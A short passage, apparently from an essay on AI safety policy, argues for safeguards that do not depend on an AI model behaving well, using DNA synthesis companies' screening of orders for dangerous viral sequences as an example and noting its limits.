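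The nuclear regulators' advice to plan for an AI component's failure may be easier to apply to general-purpose models. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. That check does not depend on whether the customer's chatbot refused to help, and inspectors can test it by placing suspicious orders. It would not stop someone who could make the DNA without such a company, and it does not protect against cyberattacks.
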